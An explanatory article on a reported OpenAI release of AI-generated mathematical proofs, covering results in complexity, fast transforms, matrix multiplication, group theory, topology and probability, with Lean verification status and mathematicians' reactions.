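The Lean certificate covers the equality of the three classes for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It does not cover the manuscript's explicit procedure for converting programs or its numerical bounds. Aaronson noted that few people doubted L = BPL, although a group of researchers had been working on a proof. The corresponding conjecture about time, P = BPP, is a separate question.

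### Unitary synthesis

The answer to the unitary synthesis problem surprised Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg, who posed it in 2007. They had asked whether a classical yes-or-no function can contain everything that makes a quantum operation hard.

The state of n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, is a list of 2^n numbers called amplitudes. A quantum computation multiplies this list by a unitary matrix, a table with 2^n rows and columns that leaves the sum of the amplitudes' squared magnitudes unchanged. Almost all such matrices require exponentially many elementary steps. The question was whether, for every unitary matrix U, there is a function A, called an oracle, that would let a quantum computer carry out U in polynomial time if each call to A took one step.

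For classical functions the answer is yes. Each query to the oracle can return one bit of the output for a given input, so n queries give the whole output. In the quantum case, an oracle could store every entry of U, but looking up the entries doesn't provide a fast way to apply the matrix. The input may be spread across all 2^n basis states, and the operation has to transform all their amplitudes together. It also can't leave behind traces of the calculation, because they would destroy the interference between the amplitudes.

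Aaronson wrote that most experts expected some unitary matrices to remain hard with any oracle. OpenAI's manuscript, dated 5 October, concludes instead that a suitable oracle exists for every n-qubit unitary matrix. If this is right, a classical function can capture the difficulty of any quantum operation, up to a polynomial factor.

The result may matter for problems such as decoding the radiation that physicists expect black holes to emit. But applying it to them would require an efficient way to construct the oracle, which the manuscript doesn't provide. For a hard matrix, computing A may be as difficult as carrying out U directly.

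### Fourier transforms and integer multiplication

The Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates the strength of n frequencies. Working out each frequency separately takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate results and needs only about n log n.

The same technique speeds up the multiplication of large numbers. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, works through 1234 × 5678. Treating the digits as two lists and adding up all products that belong to the same power of ten gives

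5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32.

Carrying the tens from right to left turns this into 7,006,652. Calculating the middle list directly takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of digits. One can avoid most of this work by taking the Fourier transforms of both lists, multiplying them entry by entry, and transforming the result back.

Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used this idea in 1971 to multiply n-bit numbers in about n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by reducing multiplication to Fourier transforms in several dimensions. Most specialists believed that n log n was the best possible.

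OpenAI's October manuscripts give slightly faster methods for both tasks. The number of steps for multiplication is about

n (log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2^(−182).

For n = 2^20, where n log n is 20n, this saves about one part in 10^54. Halving the number of steps would require log n = 2^(2^182), where 2^182 is about 6 × 10^54. The exponent for the Fourier transform was also just below 1. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that the FFT was no longer the fastest method, but only in a very theoretical sense.

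Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, nevertheless considers the improvement enormous. In the half-century after 1971, researchers removed a factor of log log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of log n. OpenAI's algorithm removes such a power, which shows that n log n is not a natural limit. Harvey proposes a new quantity, the "exponent of integer multiplication", defined as the smallest power of log n that any algorithm can reach. Before October, most experts would have said this exponent was 1.

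The new algorithm builds directly on the 2021 algorithm, so Harvey was unusually well placed to assess it. After two weeks, he thought the result was plausible but had checked few of the details. As of 20 October, he knew of no Lean proof.

Others soon enlarged the saving for the Fourier transform. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026), for example, improves the numbers in the October construction. It comes with Lean proofs, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex did much of the work on them. All these methods still saved only a tiny power of log n.

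### The November bound for the Fourier transform

On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model of such calculations. Each step in a linear circuit, such as the FFT, takes two numbers already available, multiplies each by a constant, and adds the results. The circuit's size is its number of steps.

According to Maier (2026), *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the theorem states that at least a constant times n√(log n) steps are necessary and that n(log n)^(1/2+η) steps are enough for any η above 0. The right exponent of log n is therefore 1/2, compared with 1 for the FFT and barely below 1 for the October method. For n = 2^20, ignoring constants, the FFT's n log n is 20n and n√(log n) is about 4.5n.

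The faster method starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs. This transform is a product of many simple operations. When a circuit processes many inputs together, with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial gives almost all the results exactly, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of operations. The places where the polynomial fails are known in advance, so the circuit can correct them separately.

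Proving that no circuit does better was arguably the harder half. Earlier lower bounds applied only to restricted circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for instance, requires that no constant in the circuit be larger than 1. Without such restrictions, nobody had proved for any explicit transform of this kind that the number of steps must grow faster than n. OpenAI's argument shows that a small circuit would let the Fourier matrix be written as the sum of a matrix with much repetition and a matrix with few nonzero entries. It then proves that this is impossible unless the circuit has about n√(log n) steps.

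Both halves have a Lean certificate. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt it on a home computer in about four hours and found no missing steps or additional assumptions. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, and the software rejected the altered version.

The practical effect is small. Even without a large constant, the saving for a million samples would be at most a factor of four or five, and the model leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is much of the running time of real programs. Buterin calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", a term for methods that are faster only for inputs far larger than anyone will ever use.

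### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to larger matrices, by cutting them into four blocks and then cutting each block the same way, reduces the total to about n^2.81. The smallest achievable power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. By 2024 researchers had proved that ω is at most about 2.371. ω cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

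The October release included a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. The manuscript is dated 2 October and has a Lean certificate. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, and ignoring constants, the earlier bound gives about 3 billion operations and the new one gives 1 billion. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the collection already had a bound just below 2.258 from late September.

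The proof is only 13 pages long and gets its bound from multiplying polynomials, which is much easier than multiplying matrices. To multiply two polynomials with *a* coefficients each, one can evaluate both at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the two values at each point, and reconstruct the product from the results, which takes only 2*a* − 1 multiplications.

The proof connects the two problems using Strassen's theory of rules that assign a size to every calculation of this type. The sizes must add and multiply consistently when one combines calculations, and no size may exceed the number of multiplications the calculation needs. Strassen proved that the largest size any such rule can assign to a calculation determines how many multiplications it needs for large inputs.

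Suppose a rule assigns the size n^(3t) to n × n matrix multiplication. After a step that treats the inputs and the output symmetrically, the size of polynomial multiplication is at most (2a − 1)^(1/t). The manuscript proves that this size is also at least a^(4/3). For large a, both bounds can hold only if 1/t is at least 4/3, so t is at most 3/4 and the exponent 3t is at most 9/4.

The new ingredient is the inequality used to prove the lower limit a^(4/3). It applies to calculations that can be split into blocks sharing an input. Earlier methods had to discard most of the blocks to keep the rest from interfering with each other. OpenAI's method keeps every block and loses a constant factor of five, which doesn't change the exponent.

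This argument proves that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026) gave an explicit version on 30 October in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, using a block method like Strassen's that multiplies integer matrices in n^(9/4+γ) operations for any γ above 0. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound from complex numbers to every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They also showed that this type of argument cannot bring the exponent below 9/4, but left open whether a different type could.

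OpenAI settled the question on 24 November with a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. The 111-page manuscript also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, this lower bound is 500 million.

The proof of the lower bound is by contradiction. It uses networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, where each node reads at most three bits. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to compress these networks repeatedly until they were smaller than the minimum size established by a separate theorem.

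The Lean certificate covers the exponent, but only for programs limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. The formalization does not include the exact bound n^(9/4)/2 for programs with division.

Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had doubted this, but was more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 at all. He had expected that to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the central open problem of the field. Earlier lower bounds had improved only the constant in front of n², for example to 2.5n², so they did not affect the exponent.

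## The results in group theory, topology, geometry and probability

Some but not all of the best-known results outside number theory and computer science have Lean certificates. *What the Machine Invented* examined 38 prominent families from across the release and in mid-October recorded a formalization of the main theorem for 19 of them.

### Amenability and Thompson's group F

A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube. Doing two of them in a row gives another operation in the group, and so does undoing one. The integers also form a group, with each number acting as a shift along a line.

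A group is amenable if one can give every subset a share of the whole, between 0 and 1, so that the share of two disjoint sets combined is the sum of their shares, and shifting a set by a group element doesn't change its share. The integers are amenable. Shifting the even numbers by one gives the odd numbers, so the two sets have equal shares of 1/2.

The free group on two generators is not amenable. Its elements are strings of a, b and their inverses a⁻¹ and b⁻¹, where a symbol cancels only when it is next to its own inverse. Putting an a in front of every string that begins with a⁻¹ produces every string that does not begin with a. The share of strings beginning with a and the share beginning with a⁻¹ must therefore add up to 1. The same holds for b and b⁻¹, so four non-overlapping sets would have a total share of 2, which is impossible.

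Thompson's group F consists of ways to stretch and compress the interval from 0 to 1 without changing the order of its points. The graph of each element consists of straight segments whose slopes are powers of 2, and the segments meet at fractions such as 3/8, whose denominators are powers of 2. One element compresses the first half of the interval to half its length, moves the third quarter without changing its length, and stretches the last quarter to twice its length. F contains no free group on two generators, so the argument above does not apply to it, and it is too complicated for the usual proofs of amenability. Kim and Lodha (2026), in *A note on the proof of nonamenability of F*, trace the amenability problem to a letter that Richard Thompson wrote in 1973.

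OpenAI's manuscript of 23 September proves that F is not amenable. This is a full solution with a Lean certificate. Kim and Lodha's simplified version, written without AI and dated eight days after the release, is a few pages long.

The proof is by contradiction. If F were amenable, there would be a way to pick a random finite set P of these fractions so that applying any element of F to P leaves its distribution unchanged. P would also have probability 1 of containing any given finite set of the fractions. This is possible because amenability requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many disjoint events at a time.

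The next step assigns to each P a point c(P) in a ball of infinite dimension. Fix two separate intervals inside the line, stretch the part of P in each one to full length, and call the results P₀ and P₁. Then

c(P) = f((c(P₀) + c(P₁))/2).

The two parts have fewer points than P, so the calculation eventually stops. The map f moves every point of the ball by at least some fixed distance and stretches distances by less than a factor of √2. No continuous map of a finite-dimensional ball to itself moves every point, but Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld proved in 1983 that maps like f exist in infinite dimensions.

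Elements of F can carry any two separate pieces of the line onto the two fixed intervals, provided the pieces keep their order, so the average squared distance between the points for two such pieces is always the same number, q. We now split each interval into two smaller pieces in the same way and take the midpoint of each pair of points. By elementary geometry, the average squared distance between the two midpoints is q/2. Applying f must bring this average back to q, but f increases squared distances by a factor of less than 2, so q must be 0. All the points then coincide on average, so f would hardly move them, which contradicts the choice of f.

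Other mathematicians quickly built on the theorem. In *C\*-selflessness and Z-stability for Thompson's group F*, Bruce and Geffen (2026) used it to prove two structural properties of an operator algebra associated with F. They also report a recent proof that F is sofic, which means that finite permutations can approximate the group even though it is not amenable. *Thompson's group F is not weakly amenable* (2026) strengthens OpenAI's result by showing that F also fails a condition weaker than amenability.

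### The Boone–Higman conjecture

Finitely many generators and finitely many rules, such as ab = ba, are enough to describe many infinite groups. The word problem is to find a procedure that decides whether a given string of generators equals the identity, the operation that changes nothing. Some groups have no such procedure.

In the 1970s William Boone and Graham Higman conjectured that a group with finitely many generators has a solvable word problem exactly when it is contained in a simple group with finitely many generators and rules. A group is simple if adding the rule w = 1, for any element w other than the identity, reduces the group to a single element.

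Boone and Higman proved one direction. To decide whether a string w equals the identity in such a simple group, one can run two searches side by side. The first looks for a derivation of w = 1 from the rules. The second adds w = 1 as a new rule and looks for a derivation that every generator equals 1. If w is the identity, the first search succeeds. Otherwise the second does, because the group is simple.

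The other direction requires constructing a suitable simple group that contains any given group with a solvable word problem. Mathematicians had managed this only for particular classes of groups. OpenAI reports a construction for all of them, which would settle the conjecture in full. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Xiaolei Wu noted that the simple group can satisfy a much stronger finiteness condition than the conjecture requires. Henry Wilton, who named the conjecture among at least a dozen results he cared about, expected checking them all to take months. *What the Machine Invented* does not cover this family, and without a confirmed certificate the result is best treated as reported, not proved.

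### Kaplansky's conjectures and groups that are not sofic

Irving Kaplansky's conjectures concern sums of group elements, such as g + 2h, which are multiplied by expanding the brackets. One conjecture was that if ab = 1, then ba = 1. This holds for square tables of numbers, but it can fail for operations on infinite lists. For example, adding a zero to the front of a list and then deleting the first entry restores the list, but deleting the first entry and then adding a zero loses the original first entry.

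Kaplansky proved his direct-finiteness conjecture for coefficients that are ordinary numbers. OpenAI's counterexample takes its coefficients from arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. *A Note on OpenAI's Construction of Counterexamples to Kaplansky's Direct-Finiteness Conjecture* (2026) explains the construction and extends it to arithmetic modulo every prime.

A second counterexample refutes Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture. The conjecture says that if no element of a group except the identity can give the identity when multiplied by itself repeatedly, then the product of two nonzero sums of group elements is nonzero. In OpenAI's construction, every term in the expanded product appears an even number of times, so the product is zero when 1 + 1 = 0. Both counterexamples have Lean certificates. The constructions involve numbers as large as e^300000, so the proofs show that the groups exist but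 don't provide one small enough to write out.

The first counterexample also yields a group that is not sofic, as OpenAI's August result had done by other means. A related manuscript reports a hyperbolic group, one whose large-scale geometry resembles negatively curved space, that is not residually finite. This means that some two distinct elements of the group have the same image in every finite quotient. On 7 October, one day after the release, Harjas Sandhu used AI to turn this into a hyperbolic group that is not even sofic. Sandhu and Thom (2026) then wrote a readable version, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, which proves the ingredients it takes from OpenAI. Every residually finite group is sofic, so their example also shows that not all hyperbolic groups are residually finite, without relying on OpenAI's manuscript.

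### From groups to spaces: the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture

For every group there is a space whose loops combine in the same way as the group's elements and which has no higher-dimensional holes. Topologists call such a space aspherical. The surface of a ring doughnut is an example. Its two basic loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, correspond to the two coordinates in the group of pairs of whole numbers.

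The smallest possible dimension of such a space is the group's geometric dimension. The group also has a cohomological dimension, which is calculated algebraically and is never larger. By the end of the 1960s mathematicians had proved that the two are equal, except possibly when the cohomological dimension is 2 and the geometric dimension is 3. The Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture is that this exception never occurs.

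OpenAI reports a group for which it does occur, which would be a full solution. The answer was less surprising than the fact that someone had found it. Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady had shown in 1997 that either this conjecture or J. H. C. Whitehead's conjecture about two-dimensional spaces must be false. Wu observed that the release had not disproved Whitehead's conjecture.

The survey of Lean files does not cover this family either. In the same area, *Two-generator presentations with a relation gap* (2026) gives a negative answer to C. T. C. Wall's 1965 question of whether a space that is two-dimensional by algebraic measures must be equivalent to a finite two-dimensional one. The answer uses a corollary from an OpenAI manuscript, and the paper suggests that readers treat the answer as conditional on that corollary.

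### The Borel conjecture in dimension four

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near every point, and a closed manifold has finite extent and no edge. In a 1953 letter to Jean-Pierre Serre, Armand Borel asked whether two closed aspherical manifolds with the same group of loops must be homeomorphic, meaning that either can be bent and stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. The Borel conjecture is that they must be. *Mapping class groups of solenoidal manifolds* (2026) lists large classes of manifolds for which mathematicians have proved it, including those with negative curvature.

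OpenAI reports that the conjecture fails in dimension four. This would refute the general statement but would not by itself settle the conjecture in dimensions five and above.

The result is stronger than an earlier one about smooth manifolds, on which one can do calculus. In *Exotic aspherical 4-manifolds*, Davis, Hayden and colleagues (2024) found pairs of closed aspherical four-dimensional manifolds that are homeomorphic but have different smooth structures. Those pairs satisfy Borel's prediction, which allows stretching with corners and creases. OpenAI's counterexample has to violate the prediction even when such stretching is allowed.

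It must also have a fairly complicated group. Davis and Hillman (2025), in *Aspherical 4-manifolds with elementary amenable fundamental group*, showed that the expected rigidity holds in dimension four for groups built in simple steps from finite and commutative ones. The methods topologists use in higher dimensions still work for these groups.

A certificate for the Borel result would take a lot of work. Before the release, Morrison judged in *Existence of an aspherical integer homology 4-sphere* that formalizing a related and much older theorem was infeasible, because Lean's shared library contained no construction of an aspherical four-dimensional manifold. OpenAI's model did formalize missing background for the Unique Games theorem, but *What the Machine Invented* gives no Lean status for the Borel family.

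According to the survey, there is no certificate for the Hilbert–Smith conjecture, another famous problem in topology. The conjecture implies that the p-adic integers, a group with an infinitely fine structure, cannot act as symmetries of a connected manifold unless some nonzero elements leave every point fixed. OpenAI's manuscript covers every dimension. Its argument is that an action ruled out by the conjecture would divide a fixed quantity into p, p², p³ and so on equal parts, which is impossible because the denominators of the parts cannot exceed a fixed size.

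### Cutting and colouring

Borsuk's conjecture says that any bounded set in nine-dimensional space can be divided into ten pieces of smaller diameter. OpenAI's counterexample comes from the lines through the origin of four-dimensional space. Each line corresponds to a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1. Such a matrix has nine independent entries, so each line becomes a point in nine-dimensional space. Two of these points are furthest apart when their lines are perpendicular, so a piece of smaller diameter cannot contain the points of two perpendicular lines. The proof, which has a Lean certificate, shows that at least 11 such pieces are necessary. It leaves dimensions four to eight undecided.

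The theorem that five colours are not enough for the plane also has a Lean certificate, but it is only a partial answer. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with a network of 1,581 points. A colouring of the plane can be so irregular that the area of a colour is undefined. OpenAI's proof first shows that if the plane has a colouring with k colours, it also has one, in a weaker sense, for which areas are defined. The proof then needs only a seven-point network at the end.

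Hadwiger's conjecture, from 1943, concerns colouring the points of a network so that linked points get different colours. Under the conjecture, any network that needs t colours can be reduced, by shrinking some links and deleting others, to t points that are all linked to each other. OpenAI's counterexample is a network in which any three points include at least one linked pair. Each colour can therefore be used for at most two points, so the network needs many colours, and the proof shows that it cannot be reduced in the way the conjecture requires. The result has a Lean certificate. It does not affect the known cases for small t, one of which is equivalent to the four-colour theorem for maps.

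### Algebraic varieties

An algebraic variety is the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations, such as a curve or a surface. In the minimal model program, mathematicians try to classify varieties by contracting superfluous parts of each one until it reaches a standard form. This is the field of Osamu Fujino, whom the manuscripts cite heavily. Mathematicians completed the classification of surfaces long ago, partly by using the geometric genus, which is the number of independent complex formulas of a certain kind for measuring area on a surface.

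Bloch's conjecture relates a surface's geometric genus to finite collections of its points, where each point has a whole-number weight. Two collections are equivalent if one can move the first to the second along curves described by a single free parameter. In the plane, any point can move to any other, so only the total weight matters. In 1968 David Mumford proved that when the geometric genus is above zero, no finite number of parameters can describe all the equivalence classes. Spencer Bloch conjectured the converse, that if the genus is zero, the total weight and one further finite-dimensional quantity determine the class.

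Mathematicians had proved this for many surfaces, and OpenAI's manuscript claims to prove it for all surfaces of genus zero, which would be a full solution. The argument adapts a technique for counting geometric objects, which normally produces a number. Here, two copies of the surface remain as variables, so the result is an equation between geometric objects. The count must equal zero because the dimensions do not match, and writing zero as a sum of contributions gives the relation between points that the conjecture requires. *What the Machine Invented* describes this as a new strategy. The manuscript has no Lean certificate.

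The Hodge conjecture predicts which topological features of a variety come from smaller varieties inside it. OpenAI's manuscript covers only abelian varieties with complex multiplication (CM). Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, and those with CM have as many extra symmetries as possible. For example, replacing x with −x and y with iy, where i is the square root of −1, leaves the elliptic curve y² = x³ − x unchanged.

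Such varieties are rare even among abelian ones. But James Milne proved in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for them implies the Tate conjecture, a counterpart of Hodge's, for all abelian varieties over finite number systems, so an accepted proof would also establish that result. This manuscript, too, has no Lean certificate.

### Random systems and their thresholds

In percolation, one keeps each link of an infinite grid with probability p and deletes it otherwise. Below a critical value of p, all connected clusters are finite, and above it an infinite cluster appears. The Ising model is a simplified magnet in which each point of a grid has a spin, up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. In two or more dimensions, most spins line up below a critical temperature. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin specialises in both models. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated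 Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) covers his protest against the release.

A threshold of this kind also exists on a branching tree. The root takes one of two states at random, and each child copies its parent with probability λ and otherwise takes a random state. If every point has two children, distant generations still carry information about the root exactly when 2λ² is greater than 1, so λ must be above about 0.71. The threshold is harder to find when each point has more than two possible states. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a family that reports the exact thresholds for three and four states, which are special cases of the general problem.

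In a spin glass, chance determines which pairs of spins tend to agree and which tend to differ. If three spins all tend to differ from each other, at least two of them must still agree, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. In a diluted spin glass, each spin interacts with only a few others on average. Random lists of 3SAT conditions behave the same way, with conditions in place of interactions.

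Physicists want to know the free energy per spin, which combines the energy of the possible arrangements with their number. Marc Mézard and Giorgio Parisi predicted a formula for its value in very large systems but did not prove it. Their method assumes that the arrangements form a hierarchy of clusters within clusters, and that the spins are independent once the position in that hierarchy is known. Dmitry Panchenko's work had left the second assumption unproved.

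OpenAI's manuscript proves the formula by attaching an artificial hierarchy of finite depth to the system. The proof has to divide by quantities that may be very small, and moving the target down by one level keeps the results from becoming too large. The theorem requires interactions of limited strength whose probabilities do not depend on the order of the spins. The repository contains a Lean proof that the catalogue does not list.

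### One technique in two unrelated solutions

Roman Sauer recognised a method from his own papers in solutions 207 and 335. The method replaces a manifold with a measurable foliated object. A foliation divides a space into layers. In the measurable version, the layers need not fit together continuously, so mathematicians can cut and rearrange them more freely than the manifold. The idea comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods.

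Sauer and Sabine Braun had used the method in a paper on macroscopic scalar curvature, which describes how a space curves by comparing the volumes of large balls. Hannah Alpert later extended that work. Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions, and that the two problems "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

His account is a first reaction, but he has used this construction several times and is well placed to recognise it. It also fits what other specialists found elsewhere in the release. The proofs about Thompson's group and Bloch's conjecture likewise use methods from distant fields, and *What the Machine Invented* repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings across its 38 families. It found no new foundational theory comparable to perfectoid spaces, the framework Peter Scholze introduced in 2011 and number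 theorists now use throughout their field.

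## The case for the release: a historic advance open to everyone

Leech and colleagues ask whether 6 October was perhaps the "biggest single day in mathematical history" so far. They cite Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist at the University of Connecticut, who was among the mathematicians who sent their first impressions of the release to Proofs and Prompts. They also cite a post by Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had little reason to advertise a competitor's work.

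Aaronson took almost the same view on 7 October, calling the day before "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history", whether people felt thrilled, depressed or angry about it. The model had found the proofs over several weeks, so his claim is about the day OpenAI made them public.

Much of the individual praise was for the quasi-Riemann theorem. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying of one of the proofs that if a human had done it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". He probably meant the same theorem, because the article's summary names it as the one that stunned leading mathematicians.

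People who welcome the release argue that the results are worth knowing, that publishing them was better than keeping them secret, and that the ideas will help people do more mathematics. A person can accept the first claim without the other two. Santens, for example, called the results "almost unbelievable" but added that much could be said about how the AI companies behave.

### Who was reacting, and to what

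The hosts of Proofs and Prompts published the first reactions on 8 October and invited more for another week. They wanted to record the community's "gut feeling" about the release. Contributors chose to write in, so people with strong feelings are probably over-represented. They gave their names but not their affiliations or career stages, because the hosts wanted to show that everyone was in this together. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether established professors were more favourable than doctoral students, who have more to lose.

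The Verge quoted more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words like "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). None of these words is clearly praise or criticism. The collection and the press interviews can't show what share of mathematicians welcomed the release, and are more useful as expert opinion on particular results. Xiaolei Wu, for instance, went through the group theory list and found "almost all the major open problems" in the field.

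In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) described much of the discussion on social media as an "ignorant cheering section". He was mainly concerned with what the results meant for AI. He argued that, without knowing how the system worked, nobody could tell whether it was a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics.

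This objection doesn't affect the specialists' opinion of the mathematics, but they had not studied the proofs either. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that people had apparently understood virtually none of them so far. The early praise therefore relied on the theorem statements and, for some, on a Lean certificate. That was enough to judge the importance of the results, because mathematicians know how much an old problem matters before anyone solves it, but not how original or instructive the proofs were.

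### The results as knowledge

As a rough measure of importance, Leech and colleagues count apparent solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. They put at least three of the release's apparent solutions at Fields Medal level. An AI ranking is a weak authority on what matters to people, but Wu's reaction also suggests that the solved problems are important. Wu noticed that some mathematicians were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important, a stage Wu had "already passed".

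In the first version of his post, Aaronson listed the results he expected to follow most closely. One of his favourite problems since 1998 concerns how many entries of its input a program has to look up. If a quantum computer needs 100 lookups to answer a yes-or-no question, an ordinary computer that can flip coins may need up to about 100^k. In 1998 researchers knew only that k was between 2 and 6, which put the worst case anywhere from ten thousand to a trillion lookups. Later work narrowed the range to between 3 and 4. OpenAI reports examples that bring k almost to 4, or about 100 million lookups, which according to Aaronson "finally closes that story".

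Another example is the Flint Hills series, which adds up 1/(n³ sin² n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The terms are usually tiny, but when n is close to a multiple of π, sin n is almost zero and the term can be large. At n = 355, which is very nearly 113π, the term is about 24.6. Whether the sum is finite depends on how closely fractions can approximate π. OpenAI reports that fractions can't approximate π much better than they approximate a typical number. *La marabunta de demostraciones matemáticas de OpenAI* (Villatoro, 2026) points out that the series therefore has a finite sum.

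Villatoro, a Spanish science blogger and researcher, also notes that Google DeepMind published results from its own system, AlphaProof Nexus, in the journal *Science* the same week. It had solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős (about 2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (about 9%). OpenAI's success rate was also about 9%. The rates are hard to compare because the problems and the effort differed, but they suggest that OpenAI's release stands out more for the importance and variety of the problems than for its success rate.

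The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years to mathematicians under 40, for what they have achieved and for the promise of future work. Kontorovich's comparison with the medal needs one qualification, because a human winner can also lecture on the proof, answer questions about it and teach the method to students, while OpenAI's readers had only the manuscript to begin with. The manuscript was enough for specialists to work out the main ideas. Quanta Magazine presents this as an exception among recent AI proofs.

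The quasi-Riemann theorem was the strongest result of its kind for only about six weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner on 19 November where someone asked how many more years it would take an AI to prove the full hypothesis. He advised against being sure, since AI had already shown that no zero is more than 3/8 from the central line. The next morning he learned of Alpöge's proof.

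Most of the known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann theorem released in October, so mathematicians had them six weeks before the full proof in November. Villatoro had called the October theorem irrelevant to the hypothesis itself, and he was right in the narrow sense that the November proof uses a very different argument. The November proof doesn't make the Unique Games theorem or the result on Thompson's group less important, and both also have Lean certificates. The claim that the release was historic therefore doesn't depend on the quasi-Riemann theorem or on the manuscripts that nobody has confirmed.

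### The charge that the results have no use

The sum of the Flint Hills series has no practical use, and some critics said the same of the whole release. Aaronson accepted that the results have no direct applications, but he wrote that people who keep raising this don't understand "what mathematical progress looks like", or how it eventually advances science and technology.

The history of mathematics gives him some support. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford notes that people developed large parts of the subject because they found it beautiful and difficult, and that many of the results later proved useful. Number theory is the standard example. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for it, but since the late 1970s people have used large prime numbers to encrypt messages, including military ones.

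Such examples show that useless-looking mathematics can become useful, but they don't show how often this happens, because people remember the theorems that were later applied and forget the rest. Applications can also take a long time to appear, so their absence two months after the release is weak evidence either way.

Aaronson's answer is also conditional, since he expects practical uses only "if and when" mathematicians understand the papers. Otherwise, he says, both the understanding and the applications could be left to AI. The practical case for the release therefore rests mostly on its methods. It is weakest for results such as the October multiplication algorithm, which saves far too little to matter on any real computer, unless the method leads to something better.

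### Publishing or withholding

OpenAI said it published the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics", and released details of how it got them for transparency. It also said that it was working towards a responsible release of the model so that scientists could use it, and that testing unreleased models on mathematics helps it develop such tools faster. The company also has its own interest in publishing, because the results show what a future product can do. Villatoro suspects that technology companies care about mathematics mainly for the publicity and its effect on share prices, but that motive would not make the theorems less true or less freely available.

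Aaronson wrote that OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of the advisory group, whose members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI says only that it drew on the group's advice about how to release them.

Juhász gives a more general argument for publishing. He says he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but people often confuse this fear with the question of what mathematical research is for. He thinks its aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He says mathematicians should protect the human ability to explore the subject, but not keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". Aaronson agrees that anyone may try to solve an open problem, including a company people dislike.

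Keeping proofs secret can do harm. In the weeks before the release, rumours of OpenAI's proofs led Dor Minzer and two doctoral students to hurry out their paper on 4-to-1 games. If OpenAI had kept the proofs to itself, other mathematicians might have spent years on questions the company had already answered.

Gonzalez (2026) reports in *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* that experts have argued AI could be revolutionary for mathematics only if it supplies the proof as well as the answer. The October release meets this condition, at least formally, because every family comes with a written argument that specialists can examine. For the quasi-Riemann theorem, Leech and colleagues point to an outside replication of the Lean check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, so there is little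 room for error in how it states the theorem.

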